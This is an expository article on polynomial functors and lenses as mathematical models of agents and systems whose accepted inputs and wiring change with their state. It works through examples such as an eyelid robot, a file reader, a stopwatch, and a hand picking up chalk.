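# Polynomial functors as models of agents with changing interfaces to their environment

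## What is an agent's interface, and why would it change?

In the mathematical study of interacting systems, a system and its surroundings affect each other through an interface, which consists of the outputs the system can show and the inputs it can accept. A thermostat, for example, shows a switch setting and accepts a temperature reading. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes, and the standard models of agents give it an interface that never changes. Polynomial functors are a tool for cases where a fixed interface fits badly. They resemble the polynomials of school algebra, with sets in place of numbers, and they let the inputs a system accepts depend on what it is currently showing. They come from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose. David Spivak of the Topos Institute in Berkeley has developed much of their application to interacting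 systems since 2020.

### An agent with a fixed interface

An agent and its environment are usually modeled as taking turns indefinitely, with the agent emitting an action and the environment returning an observation. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives a typical definition of the interface as a pair of finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, each with at least two members. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. An environment is a function that takes any history ending in an action and returns a probability distribution over observations. An agent is the same kind of function with the roles of actions and observations reversed, so swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) starts from the same pair of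 sets. This convention is useful because any two agents with the same interface can face the same environment, which makes their records directly comparable.

Histories grow without limit, but a system with a memory need only keep the part of the past that matters for what it does next. The simplest model of such a system is the Moore machine, which is deterministic. It consists of three sets and two functions:

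- a set S of states, a set A of inputs and a set B of outputs;
- a readout function r, which gives an output r(s) for each state s;
- an update function u, which gives the next state u(s, a) for each state s and input a.

Given a starting state s₀ and inputs a₁, a₂, a₃, …, the machine produces the outputs bₙ = r(sₙ), where sₙ₊₁ = u(sₙ, aₙ₊₁). For an agent modeled this way, the inputs are observations and the outputs are actions.

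*Polynomial Functors* (Niu and Spivak, 2024), the main textbook on the subject, gives an example with three states, called left, right and bottom. The inputs are the colours orange and green. The left state outputs 0, and the other two output 1. Each state has one orange arrow and one green arrow to a next state, and the following run uses four of these six arrows.

| Step | State | Output shown | Input received |
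|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bottom | 1 | orange |
| 1 | left | 0 | orange |
| 2 | left | 0 | green |
| 3 | right | 1 | orange |
| 4 | left | 0 | … |

An observer outside the machine sees only the sequence 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The observer cannot tell from a 1 alone whether the machine is in the right or the bottom state. The interface is "fixed" in the sense that the observer can send either colour at any moment, because the update function is defined for every pair of a state and an input.

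### Where fixed sets fit badly

The standard example is eyesight. Smithe (2024) notes in *Structured Active Inference* that a person receives different sense data with closed eyes than with open ones. A modeller can still use a single set of observations by adding a blank observation and stipulating that closed eyes always receive it. This works, but the stipulation is not part of the interface, which on its own would still allow a person to see a landscape with closed eyes.

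A file reader makes it easier to see how much extra work such repairs take. Niu and Spivak build one in two ways, first as a Moore machine. Its inputs are "continue" and all commands of the form "read from entry s to entry t". Its outputs are the characters of the file and a "done" signal. Niu and Spivak find this design awkward because a user can send "continue" to a reader that has already finished, or a new range to a reader halfway through the old one, and the update function must assign a next state in both cases.

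Their second reader shows a flag, "ready" or "busy", beside each character. It accepts a command to read any range of entries when it is ready, but only "advance" when it is busy. For example, if the file is the word HOUSE and the reader is ready at the last letter, the command to read from entry 2 to entry 4 moves it to the O and sets the flag to busy. One "advance" moves it to the U, still busy, and a second moves it to the S, where the flag returns to ready. A file of five characters has 15 possible ranges, and the reader has one state for each: 5 ready states, in which the current entry is also the last one to read, and 10 busy ones. Its update function therefore needs 5 × 15 + 10 × 1 = 85 entries. If all 16 commands were valid in every state, the function would need 240 entries, and 155 of those would only define the results of commands that should not be sent in that state.

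Other cases are harder to fix. Smithe asks how to model an agent as it gets on a bicycle or starts to drive a car. He works within active inference, a theory that treats both perception and action as probabilistic inference, and says its current presentations give no canonical way to do this. On the bicycle, the agent can act on brakes and handlebars that it didn't have while walking. The modeller could include these from the start, but then the model would have to contain every vehicle and tool the agent will ever use.

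In the bicycle case the agent chooses the change, but an interface can also change without the agent choosing it. Spivak (2026), in *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties*, considers a sensor that loses a channel, and so part of its interface, when its own input damages it. Spivak also considers an organism that gains new capabilities from a prosthetic limb.

### Three things that can change

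These cases differ in what varies, and each kind of variation needs its own mathematics.

The inputs a system accepts can vary from moment to moment while the full set of possible inputs stays fixed, as with the file reader and the closed eyes. The accepted inputs depend on the system's output, even though the hidden state drives the system. Niu and Spivak justify this by the purpose of an interface. If the interface captures everything an outsider can perceive of the system or do to it, then an outsider who finds different inputs available has perceived a difference, and the output must include that difference. This is why the file reader needs its flag. A locked door that looks just like an unlocked one fits this convention, since both accept a push on the handle and only the result differs. For the convention to work, "output" must include posture, location, facial expression and anything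 else visible from outside.

The wiring between systems, meaning who receives what from whom, can also vary. *Poly* (Spivak, 2020) gives the example of a company that changes its supplier. The company accepts one widget per step from either supplier, and both suppliers keep offering widgets, so no system's inputs have changed. The company's current output, "supplier 1" or "supplier 2", determines whose widget it receives. Spivak's research proposal *Functorial Dynamics and Interaction* adds the examples of aircraft that communicate only within a certain range and a phone that connects through 4G or wifi depending on circumstances.

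Lastly, the set of possible inputs and outputs can grow or shrink, as with the damaged sensor and the prosthetic limb. According to Spivak's 2026 paper, earlier work let the wiring evolve but kept each system's interface fixed. He introduces polynomial trees to remove that restriction. In a polynomial tree, every exchange of an output and an input selects the next interface.

How a given case is classified depends partly on the modeller, because the stock changes only relative to a list that someone has already drawn up. Someone who foresees the sensor's failure can list "broken" among its outputs from the start, with fewer inputs accepted at that output. The failure then counts as a change in the inputs accepted now. The bicycle can be modelled the same way.

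### The vocabulary of sets and categories

A set is a collection of distinct elements, and a function from a set A to a set B assigns exactly one element of B to each element of A. The product A × B is the set of all pairs with one element from A and one from B. The disjoint sum A + B contains every element of A and every element of B, each labeled with the set it came from, so the disjoint sum of two three-element sets has six elements even if the sets overlap. The first file reader's commands form the disjoint sum of the set of 15 ranges and the set containing only the command "continue".

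A Moore machine has the same inputs in every state, so its update function takes arguments from the product S × A. The second file reader's inputs vary with its state, so its update function takes arguments from a disjoint sum with one summand for each state, the set of inputs accepted there. This sum has the 85 elements counted above.

The exponential B^A is the set of all functions from A to B. The notation agrees with arithmetic, since there are 3² = 9 functions from a two-element set to a three-element set. There is exactly one function from the empty set to any set, because there are no assignments to make, just as any number to the power 0 is 1. This case arises whenever a system stops accepting any input.

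A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows that meet end to end compose into a single arrow, and how a chain of compositions is grouped makes no difference. Each object has an identity arrow, and composing another arrow with it leaves that arrow unchanged. Sets form a category whose arrows are functions. Interfaces form another, in which an arrow from p to q is a way to fit a system with interface p inside a casing with interface q.

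A functor is a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, preserving composition and identities. Niu and Spivak begin with the functor that sends each set X to X × X. It sends a function h from X to Y to the function that applies h to both members of a pair. A pair of elements of X is equivalent to a function from a two-element set to X, so this functor is a power, and they write it y², where y marks the place for X. A polynomial functor is a sum of such powers. Each term corresponds to an output that a system can show, and the term's exponent is the set of inputs the system accepts while showing that output.

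### How the idea developed

Programming theorists used the same mathematics well before anyone applied it to agents. In 2003 Michael Abbott, Thorsten Altenkirch and Neil Ghani published *Categories of Containers*. A container describes a data type by its possible shapes and, for each shape, the slots that hold data. The shape of a list is its length, and a list of length five has five slots. Spivak notes in his proposal that "container" and "polynomial" are two names for the same thing.

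The interest in changing interfaces came instead from the study of networks. Spivak and Tan wanted a theory in which a whole network can be one component of a larger network even while its connections change when they wrote *Nesting of dynamical systems and mode-dependent networks* (2015, published in the *Journal of Complex Networks* in 2017). They gave each component a set of modes and, for each mode, its own input and output ports. Their running example is the visual system. A retinal nerve cell takes in a light level between 0 and 1 and fires when that level exceeds its stored adaptation to light by a set threshold. It takes in no light while it fires or just afterwards. A whole eye has two modes, open and shut. A component representing the pons, part of the brainstem, averages the signals from the nerve cells and shuts the eye when the average is too high. The components' states determine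 their outputs and modes, the modes determine the wiring, and the inputs arriving through the wiring determine the next states. Spivak and Tan credit Mike Field's work on asynchronous networks with making their paper possible.

Spivak later judged this framework successful but its presentation "fairly ad hoc". His 2020 paper recast it in the category of polynomial functors, which already has the operations for combining systems. The textbook began that year as part of a joint project with David Jaz Myers on categories and dynamical systems, and Niu and Spivak taught a course from a draft in the summer of 2021. The approach had spread among specialists by 2022, when, by Niu and Spivak's count, at least twelve of the 59 presentations at that year's conference on applied category theory mentioned polynomial functors or their close relatives. The 2024 text is free online, and Cambridge University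 Press published the 488-page edition in autumn 2025 (Niu and Spivak, 2025).

Toby St Clere Smithe took the idea towards living and adaptive systems, beginning with *Some Notions of (Open) Dynamical System on Polynomial Interfaces* (2021). In *Polynomial Life* (2022), a polynomial lists the shapes or configurations that an organism can take and the sensations possible in each, and the organism acts by changing shape. Smithe's 2024 paper, the source of the bicycle question, extends this to agents with explicit probabilistic models of their surroundings. Smithe describes the 2022 and 2024 papers as work in progress, and *Polynomial Life* defers the proofs of its main results to later publications.

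## How does a polynomial describe inputs that depend on a system's state?

A polynomial functor, as a sum of powers with one term for each output, has the general form

p = Σ y^p[i], with one term for each i in p(1).

The elements of p(1) are the positions of p, and the elements of p[i] are the directions at position i. Positions are outputs, broadly understood to include posture and location, and directions are inputs. Programmers who work with containers call positions "shapes" and, confusingly, directions "positions".

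Niu and Spivak give the example of a stopwatch app. It offers a start button when it stands at zero, lap and stop buttons while it runs, and start and reset buttons once it has stopped. Its polynomial is

{zero}y^{start} + {running}y^{lap, stop} + {stopped}y^{start, reset}.

Collecting like terms shortens this to y + 2y², which keeps the number of options at each position but drops their names. A polynomial with the same direction set A at every position is a monomial, By^A. This monomial is the fixed interface of a Moore machine with outputs B and inputs A.

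A robot with an eyelid will serve as the main example. With its lid open, the robot receives one of four images at each step: a wall, a door, a person or a glare of light. With its lid closed, it receives only a tick, which carries no information except that a step has passed. Its polynomial is

p = {open}y⁴ + {closed}y.

Eyes have been a standard example from the start. *Mode dependent dynamical systems and polynomial functors* (Spivak, 2020) lists the opening and closing of eyes, and the busy and ready phases of workers in a bureaucracy, among the things a single formalism should cover. Smithe's thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), also uses the example of an eye that perceives only when its lid is open, and treats directions as signals that arrive from outside.

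### Why a polynomial is a functor

Substituting a set X for y gives the set p(X). Each element of p(X) is a pair (i, g), where i is a position and g is a function from p[i] to X that labels each direction at i with an element of X. If X has three elements, the robot's p(X) has 3⁴ + 3 = 84 elements, because there are 81 ways to label the four images at "open" and 3 ways to label the tick at "closed".

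This also explains why p(1) denotes the set of positions. If X has one element, there is only one way to label the directions at each position, so p(X) has one element per position. If X is empty, a labeling exists only at positions with no directions, so p(0) is the set of positions that accept no input. Likewise, in school algebra, p(1) is the sum of a polynomial's coefficients and p(0) is its constant term.

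A functor must act on functions as well as on sets. Given a function h from X to Y, the function p(h) keeps the position and replaces each label x by h(x). For example, p({a, b, c}) contains the element "open" with the labels a, a, b, c on the four images. If h sends both a and b to d and leaves c unchanged, then p(h) turns this element into "open" with the labels d, d, d, c. Relabeling with the identity changes nothing, and relabeling twice gives the same result as relabeling once with the composite function, so p satisfies both conditions for a functor.

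In *A summary of categorical structures in Poly*, Spivak (2024) distinguishes the list of positions and directions from the functor on sets, which he calls the extension of the polynomial. The difference does not matter for most purposes, because the maps between two polynomials are the same in both cases.

### Lenses

Those maps are lenses. A lens f from p to q consists of two kinds of function:

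- a function f₁ that sends each position of p to a position of q;
- for each position i of p, a function f♯ᵢ that sends each direction of q at f₁(i) back to a direction of p at i.

Niu and Spivak give the example of a coin jar and its owner. The jar has the polynomial {open}y^{penny, nickel, dime, quarter} + {closed}y⁰, so it accepts four kinds of coin when open and nothing when closed. The owner has three moods, each with its own options. A needy owner can save or spend, a greedy owner can accept, reject or ask for more, and a content owner can count or rest.

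In the lens from owner to jar, a needy or greedy owner keeps the jar open, and a content owner keeps it closed. When a coin arrives, a needy owner spends a penny and saves anything larger. A greedy owner asks for more after a penny or a nickel and accepts a dime or a quarter. The lens specifies no response for a content owner, because no coin can arrive. The lens therefore maps the owner's mood forward to the jar's state, and the coin back to the owner's action.

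The number of lenses from this owner to this jar is the product of the number of options for each state of the owner. The needy owner has 2⁴ = 16 ways to respond to the four coins if the jar is open and one way if it is closed, which makes 17 options. The greedy owner has 3⁴ + 1 = 82, and the content owner again has 17, so there are 17 × 82 × 17 = 23,698 lenses. In general, each position i of p contributes a factor equal to the number of elements of q(p[i]).

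*Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* (2026) applies the same definition to software. There, a position is an argument to a function, and its directions are the results the function may return for that argument. A lens from p to q is then a program that implements one function by calling another. It translates the argument it received, calls the other function, and translates the result back.

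The backward arrows follow from reading polynomials as functors. Formally, a lens from p to q is a natural transformation, which is a family of functions from p(X) to q(X), one for every set X, that agrees with all relabelings. Suppose we have a position i of p whose directions are labeled with elements of X, and we want to produce a position of q whose directions are also labeled from X. We know nothing about X, so the only labels available are those already on the directions at i. So for each direction of q, we must pick a direction of p and copy its label. These choices form a function from the directions of q to the directions of p. Niu and Spivak use the Yoneda lemma, a basic theorem of category theory, to prove that nothing else is possible.

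### Systems on a polynomial interface

A dependent dynamical system with state set S and interface p is a lens from Sy^S to p. The monomial Sy^S has one position for each state, and at each position it has every state as a direction. Written out, the lens consists of a readout function r from S to p(1) and, for each state s, an update function u_s from p[r(s)] to S. One step runs like this:

1. The system is in state s and shows the position r(s).
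2. Its surroundings choose a direction d from p[r(s)].
3. The system moves to the state u_s(d).

The set S appears twice because it represents both the system's current state and its next state. Niu and Spivak acknowledge that only the labels connect the two copies. The polynomials {4, 6}y^{4, 6} and {3, 5}y^{6, 7} are isomorphic, but only the first can serve as a set of states, because 3 and 5 are not among the possible next states in the second. This doesn't matter for a single step, but a system that runs for several steps needs a rule that matches each next state with a current one.

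Computer scientists usually describe such systems as coalgebras. A coalgebra for p is a set S with a function from S to p(S). Since an element of p(S) is a position with a state assigned to each direction, this function gives every state an output and a successor for each accepted input. For fixed interfaces, Spivak's 2020 paper states that Moore machines with inputs A and outputs B, coalgebras for By^A, and lenses from Sy^S to By^A are the same thing. He adds that the coalgebra and lens descriptions carry over to any polynomial. This follows from the counting rule for lenses, because each position of Sy^S contributes a choice of one element of p(S), and making one such choice for every state is the same as giving a function from S to p(S). Spivak prefers lenses because using them puts systems, interfaces and the connections between them in one category.

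Here is an eyelid robot with three states. A dash means that the robot does not accept that input in that state.

| State | Position shown | wall | door | person | glare | tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| watching | open | watching | watching | tracking | resting | – |
| tracking | open | watching | tracking | tracking | tracking | – |
| resting | closed | – | – | – | – | watching |

The table has nine entries to fill in, four for each open state and one for the closed state. Each row gives the coalgebra's value at one state. For example, the coalgebra sends "watching" to the position "open" with the labels watching, watching, tracking, resting.

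Suppose the robot starts in "watching" and receives images of a person, a glare, a wall and another glare. It moves to "tracking", stays there after the first glare, returns to "watching" and ends in "resting", where its lid is closed. The next tick opens the lid again. An outsider sees the lid stay open after the first glare and close after the second, although it was open just before both. The difference comes from the robot's hidden state, which affects what the robot does with an image but not whether it can receive one.

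### What the polynomial rules out

There are 84³ = 592,704 robots with three states, since the designer chooses one of the 84 elements of p(S) for each state. This count treats systems that differ only in the names of their states as different. On the fixed interface 2y⁴, where the robot accepts four images whether its lid is open or closed, each state has 2 × 3⁴ = 162 possibilities, which gives 162³ = 4,251,528 systems. The difference comes entirely from systems with at least one closed state.

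| States with the lid closed | Systems on {open}y⁴ + {closed}y | Systems on 2y⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 531,441 | 531,441 |
| 1 | 59,049 | 1,594,323 |
| 2 | 2,187 | 1,594,323 |
| 3 | 27 | 531,441 |
| Total | 592,704 | 4,251,528 |

The two interfaces give the same number of robots that never close their eyes. For each closed state, the polynomial requires one successor, chosen from three states, while the fixed interface requires four, one for each image, which can be chosen in 81 ways. All four images lead to the same next state in only three of those ways. In the other 78, the robot reacts differently to different images even though its eyes are closed.

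Every robot on the polynomial interface also appears on the fixed interface, 2y⁴, as a robot whose next state doesn't depend on the image when its eyes are closed. In each of the remaining 3,658,824 systems on 2y⁴, the image affects the robot's next state in at least one state where its eyes are closed. The polynomial adds no new robots, but it prevents a designer, or a program that searches through designs, from producing these impossible ones.

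### A file reader and a robot on a grid

The file reader with "ready" and "busy" flags is another dependent dynamical system. Each of its 15 states for a five-character file is a pair (s, t) of a current entry s and a final entry t. Niu and Spivak allow 256 characters, so the polynomial is

256y¹⁵ + 256y,

where the first term contains the "ready" positions and the second contains the "busy" ones. A range that the reader receives when it is ready becomes its next state, and "advance" takes (s, t) to (s + 1, t).

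All files of the same length share this interface, and a file's contents affect only the readout function. If the file is the word HOUSE, the reader shows just nine of the 512 positions: "ready" with any of the five letters, and "busy" with any letter but the last. The outsider cannot see the second number in the state. In states (3, 4) and (3, 5), the reader shows "busy" and the letter U, and accepts only "advance". After that command, the reader is ready if it started at (3, 4) and still busy if it started at (3, 5).

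Niu and Spivak describe a robot that moves on an n × n grid. Its state is its square (i, j), and its position is that same square, so none of its state is hidden. A direction is a pair (d, e) of moves, each −1, 0 or +1, and the next state is (i + d, j + e). The polynomial has no directions that would take the robot off the grid. If i = 1, d can only be 0 or +1, and if i = n, d can only be −1 or 0. The same holds for j and e.

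On a 7 × 7 grid, each of the 4 corners allows 4 moves, each of the 20 other edge squares allows 6, and each of the 25 inner squares allows 9. The interface is therefore 4y⁴ + 20y⁶ + 25y⁹, and the update needs 16 + 120 + 225 = 361 entries. If every square allowed 9 moves, the update would need 441 entries, 80 of them to define what happens when the robot walks into the wall.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the robot. If walls physically stop it, a command to drive into one has a result, such as a bump, so the model should include that command. The polynomial with fewer directions suits a controller that never issues such commands because they have no meaning on that square.

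The grid robot is an example of a dependent dynamical system built from a directed graph. Any directed graph gives such a system, with its vertices as both the states and the positions. The directions at a vertex are the edges that leave it, and each edge takes the system to the vertex it points to.

### Positions where the system stops

The number of directions at a position can be zero, and the system then stops. Niu and Spivak use this for an automaton that reads a word symbol by symbol and halts once it has accepted. With a set A of symbols, its interface is

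{reject}y^A + {accept}y⁰, or y^A + 1 for short.

In a rejecting state, the automaton reads another symbol. In an accepting state, it has no inputs, so its update function must be the only function from the empty set to S, and the designer has no transitions to specify. With the fixed interface 2y^A, however, an accepting state needs a successor for every symbol, so the automaton can keep reading and leave that state.

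The example in the textbook has three states and two symbols, orange and green.

| State | Position shown | orange | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | reject | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | reject | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | accept | – | – |

The automaton accepts a word if it reaches state 3 exactly at the last symbol. It accepts both orange, orange and orange, green, orange, orange. It rejects green, green because that word ends in state 1. It also rejects three oranges in a row because it halts after two and leaves the last one unread. It accepts only the words that end with two consecutive oranges and contain no earlier pair, and it accepts all of them.

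Lynch (2023), in *Compositional Wizards*, uses the same method to model an installation wizard, a program that shows a text and two buttons at each step. The interface String·y² has one position for each text, and each position has two directions, one per button. A wizard also has to finish, so Lynch adds 1 to the polynomial so that some states can be final. Adding a larger set B instead of 1 allows several endings, such as success and failure.

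The robot's closed lid has the exponent 1, so the robot can still receive a tick and the lid can open again. If the term were {closed}y⁰, the robot would have no possible input and could never leave its first closed state. The coin jar's polynomial has this problem. It correctly describes which coins fit through the slot, but a dynamical system with that interface would be unable to change state once the jar closed.

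To let a system idle, a modeller can multiply its polynomial by y, which adds one direction at every position, and have that direction leave the state unchanged. An idling system then keeps its state for one step and can still respond to an input at the next.

### Why the hidden state does not set the inputs

In all these systems, the hidden state affects the accepted inputs only through the position. The update function at state s has domain p[r(s)], so two states with the same readout accept the same inputs. Niu and Spivak point out that an outsider could detect any change in the available inputs. If the hidden state changes but the position doesn't, the outsider sees no difference, so the available inputs must stay the same.

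The rule is only a mild restriction in most cases. Suppose each state s of a system has its own set A(s) of accepted inputs. A modeller can turn it into a dependent dynamical system by defining the position as a pair of the original output and A(s). Beyond the original output, the position reveals only which inputs the system accepts. If there are only two possible sets, as with the file reader, a flag with two values can replace A(s) in the pair.

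The argument is most convincing when someone selects the inputs, because a user who presses buttons has to know which buttons there are. It is less convincing for Smithe's reading of directions as signals that arrive from outside. Light falls on a camera whether or not the camera works, and no one has to know whether the image gets through.

### A sensor that fails silently

Suppose the robot's camera fails while the lid is open. The robot looks the same as before, but it now takes in no more than it would with the lid closed. The definition still gives this state all four directions of "open", because the state shows "open", even though it would be natural to give it only one direction, the tick.

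To keep the failure silent, the modeller has to put it into the update functions. The robot gets a fourth state, "dead", which shows "open" and ignores every image. Something must also bring the robot into that state, so let a glare during tracking destroy the camera. The rows for watching and resting stay as they were, and the other two become:

| State | Position shown | wall | door | person | glare | tick |
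|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tracking | open | watching | tracking | tracking | dead | – |
| dead | open | dead | dead | dead | dead | – |

The polynomial is still {open}y⁴ + {closed}y. An outsider can't see the failure but can test for it by showing the robot a wall and then a glare. If the robot is working and its lid is open, the wall puts it in "watching" from either of its two working open states, and the glare then makes it close its lid. A robot with a dead camera keeps its lid open.

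This encoding works, but it uses four entries to record that four images make no difference. The polynomial avoids this for the closed lid by giving it only one direction. The robot learns equally little from its surroundings in both cases, and the dead camera gets four directions only because an outsider can see the closed lid but not the fault. A polynomial interface describes which inputs the surroundings may send, and some of those inputs may have no effect.

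If the robot has a warning light, the modeller can add a third term and use {open}y⁴ + {closed}y + {failed}y. The failure then changes the accepted inputs, as intended, but it is no longer silent. The Topos Institute lists a GPS going offline as a case where a system's state changes the sort of information that flows. In this model, whether the interface changes depends on what the receiver displays. If it displays "no signal", it has moved to a new position. If it keeps displaying its last known location, its position is unchanged, and its interface still accepts satellite signals that it can no longer use.

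The modeller can also treat the camera and the robot's controller as two systems, each with its own interface. The camera can then show "no picture" to the controller while the robot as a whole still shows "open" to a passer-by. The controller can react, for example by closing the lid, and the passer-by learns of the fault only then.

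## How are such systems connected, and how can the connections change?

Connecting two systems takes two operations. The parallel product places their interfaces side by side, and a lens then determines what each system receives. The parallel product of p and q is

p ⊗ q = Σ y^(p[i] × q[j]), with one term for each position i of p and each position j of q.

A position of p ⊗ q is a pair of positions, one from p and one from q, and a direction at that position is a pair of directions, one from each. If one system has states S and interface p, and another has states T and interface q, together they have states S × T and interface p ⊗ q. At every step, each system outputs a position and receives an input. Niu and Spivak compare this to putting two systems in the same room without letting them interact.

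Exponents multiply under ⊗, as in Spivak's example (y³ + y) ⊗ (y² + 1) = y⁶ + y² + 2. The final 2 counts the positions where the right-hand system has halted. A pair of directions needs a direction from each side, so if one system halts, the other stops too. In the ordinary product of polynomials, the exponents add and each direction belongs to only one of the two interfaces, so this product describes a single system that uses one interface or the other at each step.

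### Interaction patterns

An interaction pattern is a lens from a parallel product p₁ ⊗ … ⊗ pₖ to an outer interface q. Its forward part combines the positions of the inner systems into one externally visible position. Its backward part uses those inner positions and an input from outside to determine each inner system's direction. An inner system can therefore receive another inner system's position as input.

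A thermostat in a heated room is a simple case. Let T be the set of temperatures and W the set of possible weather conditions. The interfaces are:

- thermostat: {on, off}y^T, which shows a switch setting and accepts a temperature;
- room: Ty^(W × {on, off}), which shows a temperature and accepts the weather and a switch setting;
- heated room as a whole: Ty^W, which shows a temperature and accepts the weather.

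The pattern is a lens from thermostat ⊗ room to the whole. Its forward map takes a switch setting and a temperature and returns only the temperature, so the switch is invisible from outside. Its backward map takes the switch setting, the temperature and the weather, then passes the temperature to the thermostat, and the weather and the switch setting to the room. Engineers draw this arrangement as two boxes inside a larger box, with wires for the switch setting, the temperature and the weather.

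All three interfaces here are monomials, and the lens only copies, moves or drops values. According to Spivak, wiring diagrams correspond to exactly the lenses of this kind. Other lenses can also compute new values. For example, a lens could output the average of several temperatures to the outside world.

Patterns can be nested because lenses compose. Once the thermostat and the room have dynamics, the heated room they form is an ordinary dynamical system on Ty^W, so it can serve as one room of a house in a larger pattern.

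### Closing a system off

If the outer interface is y, which has one position and one direction, the outside world receives no information from the system and can send it only the signal that a step has passed. A lens from p to y must send every position of p to the single position of y, so it is determined by a choice of one direction at each position of p. The inner systems then supply all of each other's inputs.

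Take the robot with an eyelid, whose interface is {open}y⁴ + {closed}y, and put a lamp in front of it. The lamp projects one of the robot's four images (wall, door, person or glare) and accepts only a tick, so its interface is 4y. The parallel product is

(y⁴ + y) ⊗ 4y = 4y⁴ + 4y.

There are four positions with the lid open, one for each image on the lamp, and at each of them the robot can receive any of four images. There are four more with the lid closed, where it can receive only a tick. The number of lenses to y is therefore 4⁴ × 1⁴ = 256. In one, every image the lamp projects reaches the open eye unchanged. Another 23 swap the images around without losing any. In four, the open eye always receives the same image, whatever the lamp projects. The remaining 228 make some of the lamp's images indistinguishable to the robot.

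Suppose the pattern is the faithful one and the lamp repeats the sequence person, glare, wall, glare. The robot follows the earlier three-state table, so in "watching" it closes its lid after a glare, and in "tracking" it ignores glares. The robot and lamp have 3 × 4 = 12 joint states.

| Step | Lamp projects | Robot's state | Lid | Robot receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | person | watching | open | person |
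| 1 | glare | tracking | open | glare |
| 2 | wall | tracking | open | wall |
| 3 | glare | watching | open | glare |
| 4 | person | resting | closed | tick |
| 5 | glare | watching | open | glare |
| 6 | wall | resting | closed | tick |
| 7 | glare | watching | open | glare |

Step 7 has the same joint state as step 3, so the last four steps repeat forever. From step 3 on, the robot's lid is closed whenever the lamp projects anything but a glare. This behaviour comes from the robot's rule, the lamp's sequence and the pattern together.

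The influence runs only one way here because the lamp accepts only ticks. A lamp with a sensor for the lid has the interface 4y², and the product becomes 4y⁸ + 4y², with 8⁴ × 2⁴ = 65,536 ways to close the system. If this lamp holds its image while the lid is closed, the robot sees the person after all.

Niu and Spivak prove a general rule behind these counts. Closing off p and q together means choosing a way to close p for each position of q, and a way to close q for each position of p. There are 4 ways to close the robot, which has two positions, and 2⁴ = 16 ways to close the lamp with the sensor, which has four positions. This gives 4⁴ × 16² = 65,536 ways to close them together, the same total as before.

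### Connections that depend on positions

The backward part of a lens can use the current positions in any way, so it can also use them to decide who is connected to whom. The company that switches between two suppliers works like this. If W is the set of widgets, the company has the interface 2y^W and each supplier has the interface Wy. The pattern is a lens

2y^W ⊗ Wy ⊗ Wy → y.

Its backward part is a function from 2 × W × W to W. It sends (1, w, w′) to w and (2, w, w′) to w′, discarding the other supplier's widget in each case.

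In the textbook version of the example, one supplier makes gizmos, from a set G, and the other makes widgets, from a set W. The company's interface is {1}y^G + {2}y^W, so switching suppliers changes both the source of its input and the kind of input it accepts.

Spivak's 2020 paper also models a person who attaches one machine part to another. The person has the interface 2y, the sending part has Xy and the receiving part has y^X. The receiving part accepts an element of X at every step, so Spivak has to supply a default value x₀ for when nothing is attached. In the textbook, the receiving part has separate positions for "attached" and "separated" and accepts an element of X only when attached, so it needs no default value.

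The textbook's example of a hand that picks up chalk goes furthest, because the connection there changes what the hand can do to the chalk. Let H = {down, up} be the possible heights and P = {pressed, unpressed} the possible states of the fingers. The interfaces are:

- hand: HPy^H, which shows its height and pressure and accepts the height of the chalk;
- chalk: {out}Hy^P + {in}Hy^(HP), which shows its height and whether it is in the hand.

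Chalk that is out of the hand accepts only a pressure. Chalk that is in the hand accepts a height as well, because the hand can now carry it. The pattern is a lens from hand ⊗ chalk to y. The hand always receives the chalk's height, and the chalk's input depends on the case:

- If the chalk is out and the heights differ, it receives "unpressed", whatever the fingers are doing.
- If the chalk is out and the heights agree, it receives the pressure of the fingers.
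- If the chalk is in the hand, it receives both the height and the pressure of the hand.

When the chalk is outside the hand, it falls to "down" if it is unpressed and passes into the hand at its current height if it is pressed. When it is in the hand, it moves to the hand's height, and it leaves the hand if the fingers are unpressed. In the following run, the hand repeatedly reaches down, grips, lifts and lets go.

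| Step | Hand | Chalk | Chalk receives | Chalk's next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | down, unpressed | out, down | unpressed | out, down |
| 1 | down, pressed | out, down | pressed | in, down |
| 2 | up, pressed | in, down | up, pressed | in, up |
| 3 | up, unpressed | in, up | up, unpressed | out, up |
| 4 | down, unpressed | out, up | unpressed | out, down |

Step 5 is the same as step 1. At step 2 the hand is already up but the chalk is still down, because the chalk receives the hand's new height only during that step. At step 4 the chalk stays in the air for one step before it falls.

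### Why the pattern itself never changes

In the mathematics, the wiring stays the same when the fingers close on the chalk. A single lens is used throughout, and it specifies in advance what happens in each of the 16 combinations of positions. The product of the two interfaces is 8y⁴ + 8y⁸, so the designer has picked one of 4⁸ × 8⁸ lenses, about 1.1 trillion, before the first step.

The list must cover every combination, including those that never occur. Niu and Spivak describe two boxes joined by a bond that snaps under too much force. Each box shows either a force or the word "snapped". While the bond holds, each box accepts an outside force and its neighbour's force. Once the bond snaps, each box accepts only the outside force. When the two boxes' forces add up to 100 or more, both boxes move to "snapped" and stay there. The pattern still needs an entry for the case where only one box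 has snapped. Niu and Spivak fill such entries arbitrarily, since the dynamics never reach them.

A fixed lens also has no memory. The same positions always lead to the same routing, so any history that affects the routing must be stored in the state of a connected system and shown in that system's position. This works for the bond, because each box can show that it has snapped. It is awkward for a group that gives more weight to members who have been right in the past. The members' current forecasts do not include their track records, and it would be odd to make each member store and report its own. It is more natural to store the records in the connection between the members and the group.

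### Interfaces whose positions are connections

To give a connection a state, we first need an interface on which a system can show connections. The internal hom of p and q is

[p, q] = Σ y^(Σ q[φ₁(i)]), where the outer sum has one term for each lens φ from p to q and the inner sum runs over the positions i of p.

A position of [p, q] is a lens φ from p to q. A direction at φ is a pair (i, e), where i is a position of p and e is a direction of q at φ₁(i). The pair records everything that passes through the connection in one step. The position i goes outward and becomes φ₁(i), and the direction e comes inward and becomes the direction φ♯ᵢ(e) of p.

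The robot gives a small example. There are four lenses from its interface to y, one for each image that the open eye could receive, and the robot has two positions. Hence

[{open}y⁴ + {closed}y, y] = 4y².

This is the interface of the lamp with the lid sensor. Choosing one of the four lenses means choosing an image for the robot to see, and the information returned is whether the lid is open.

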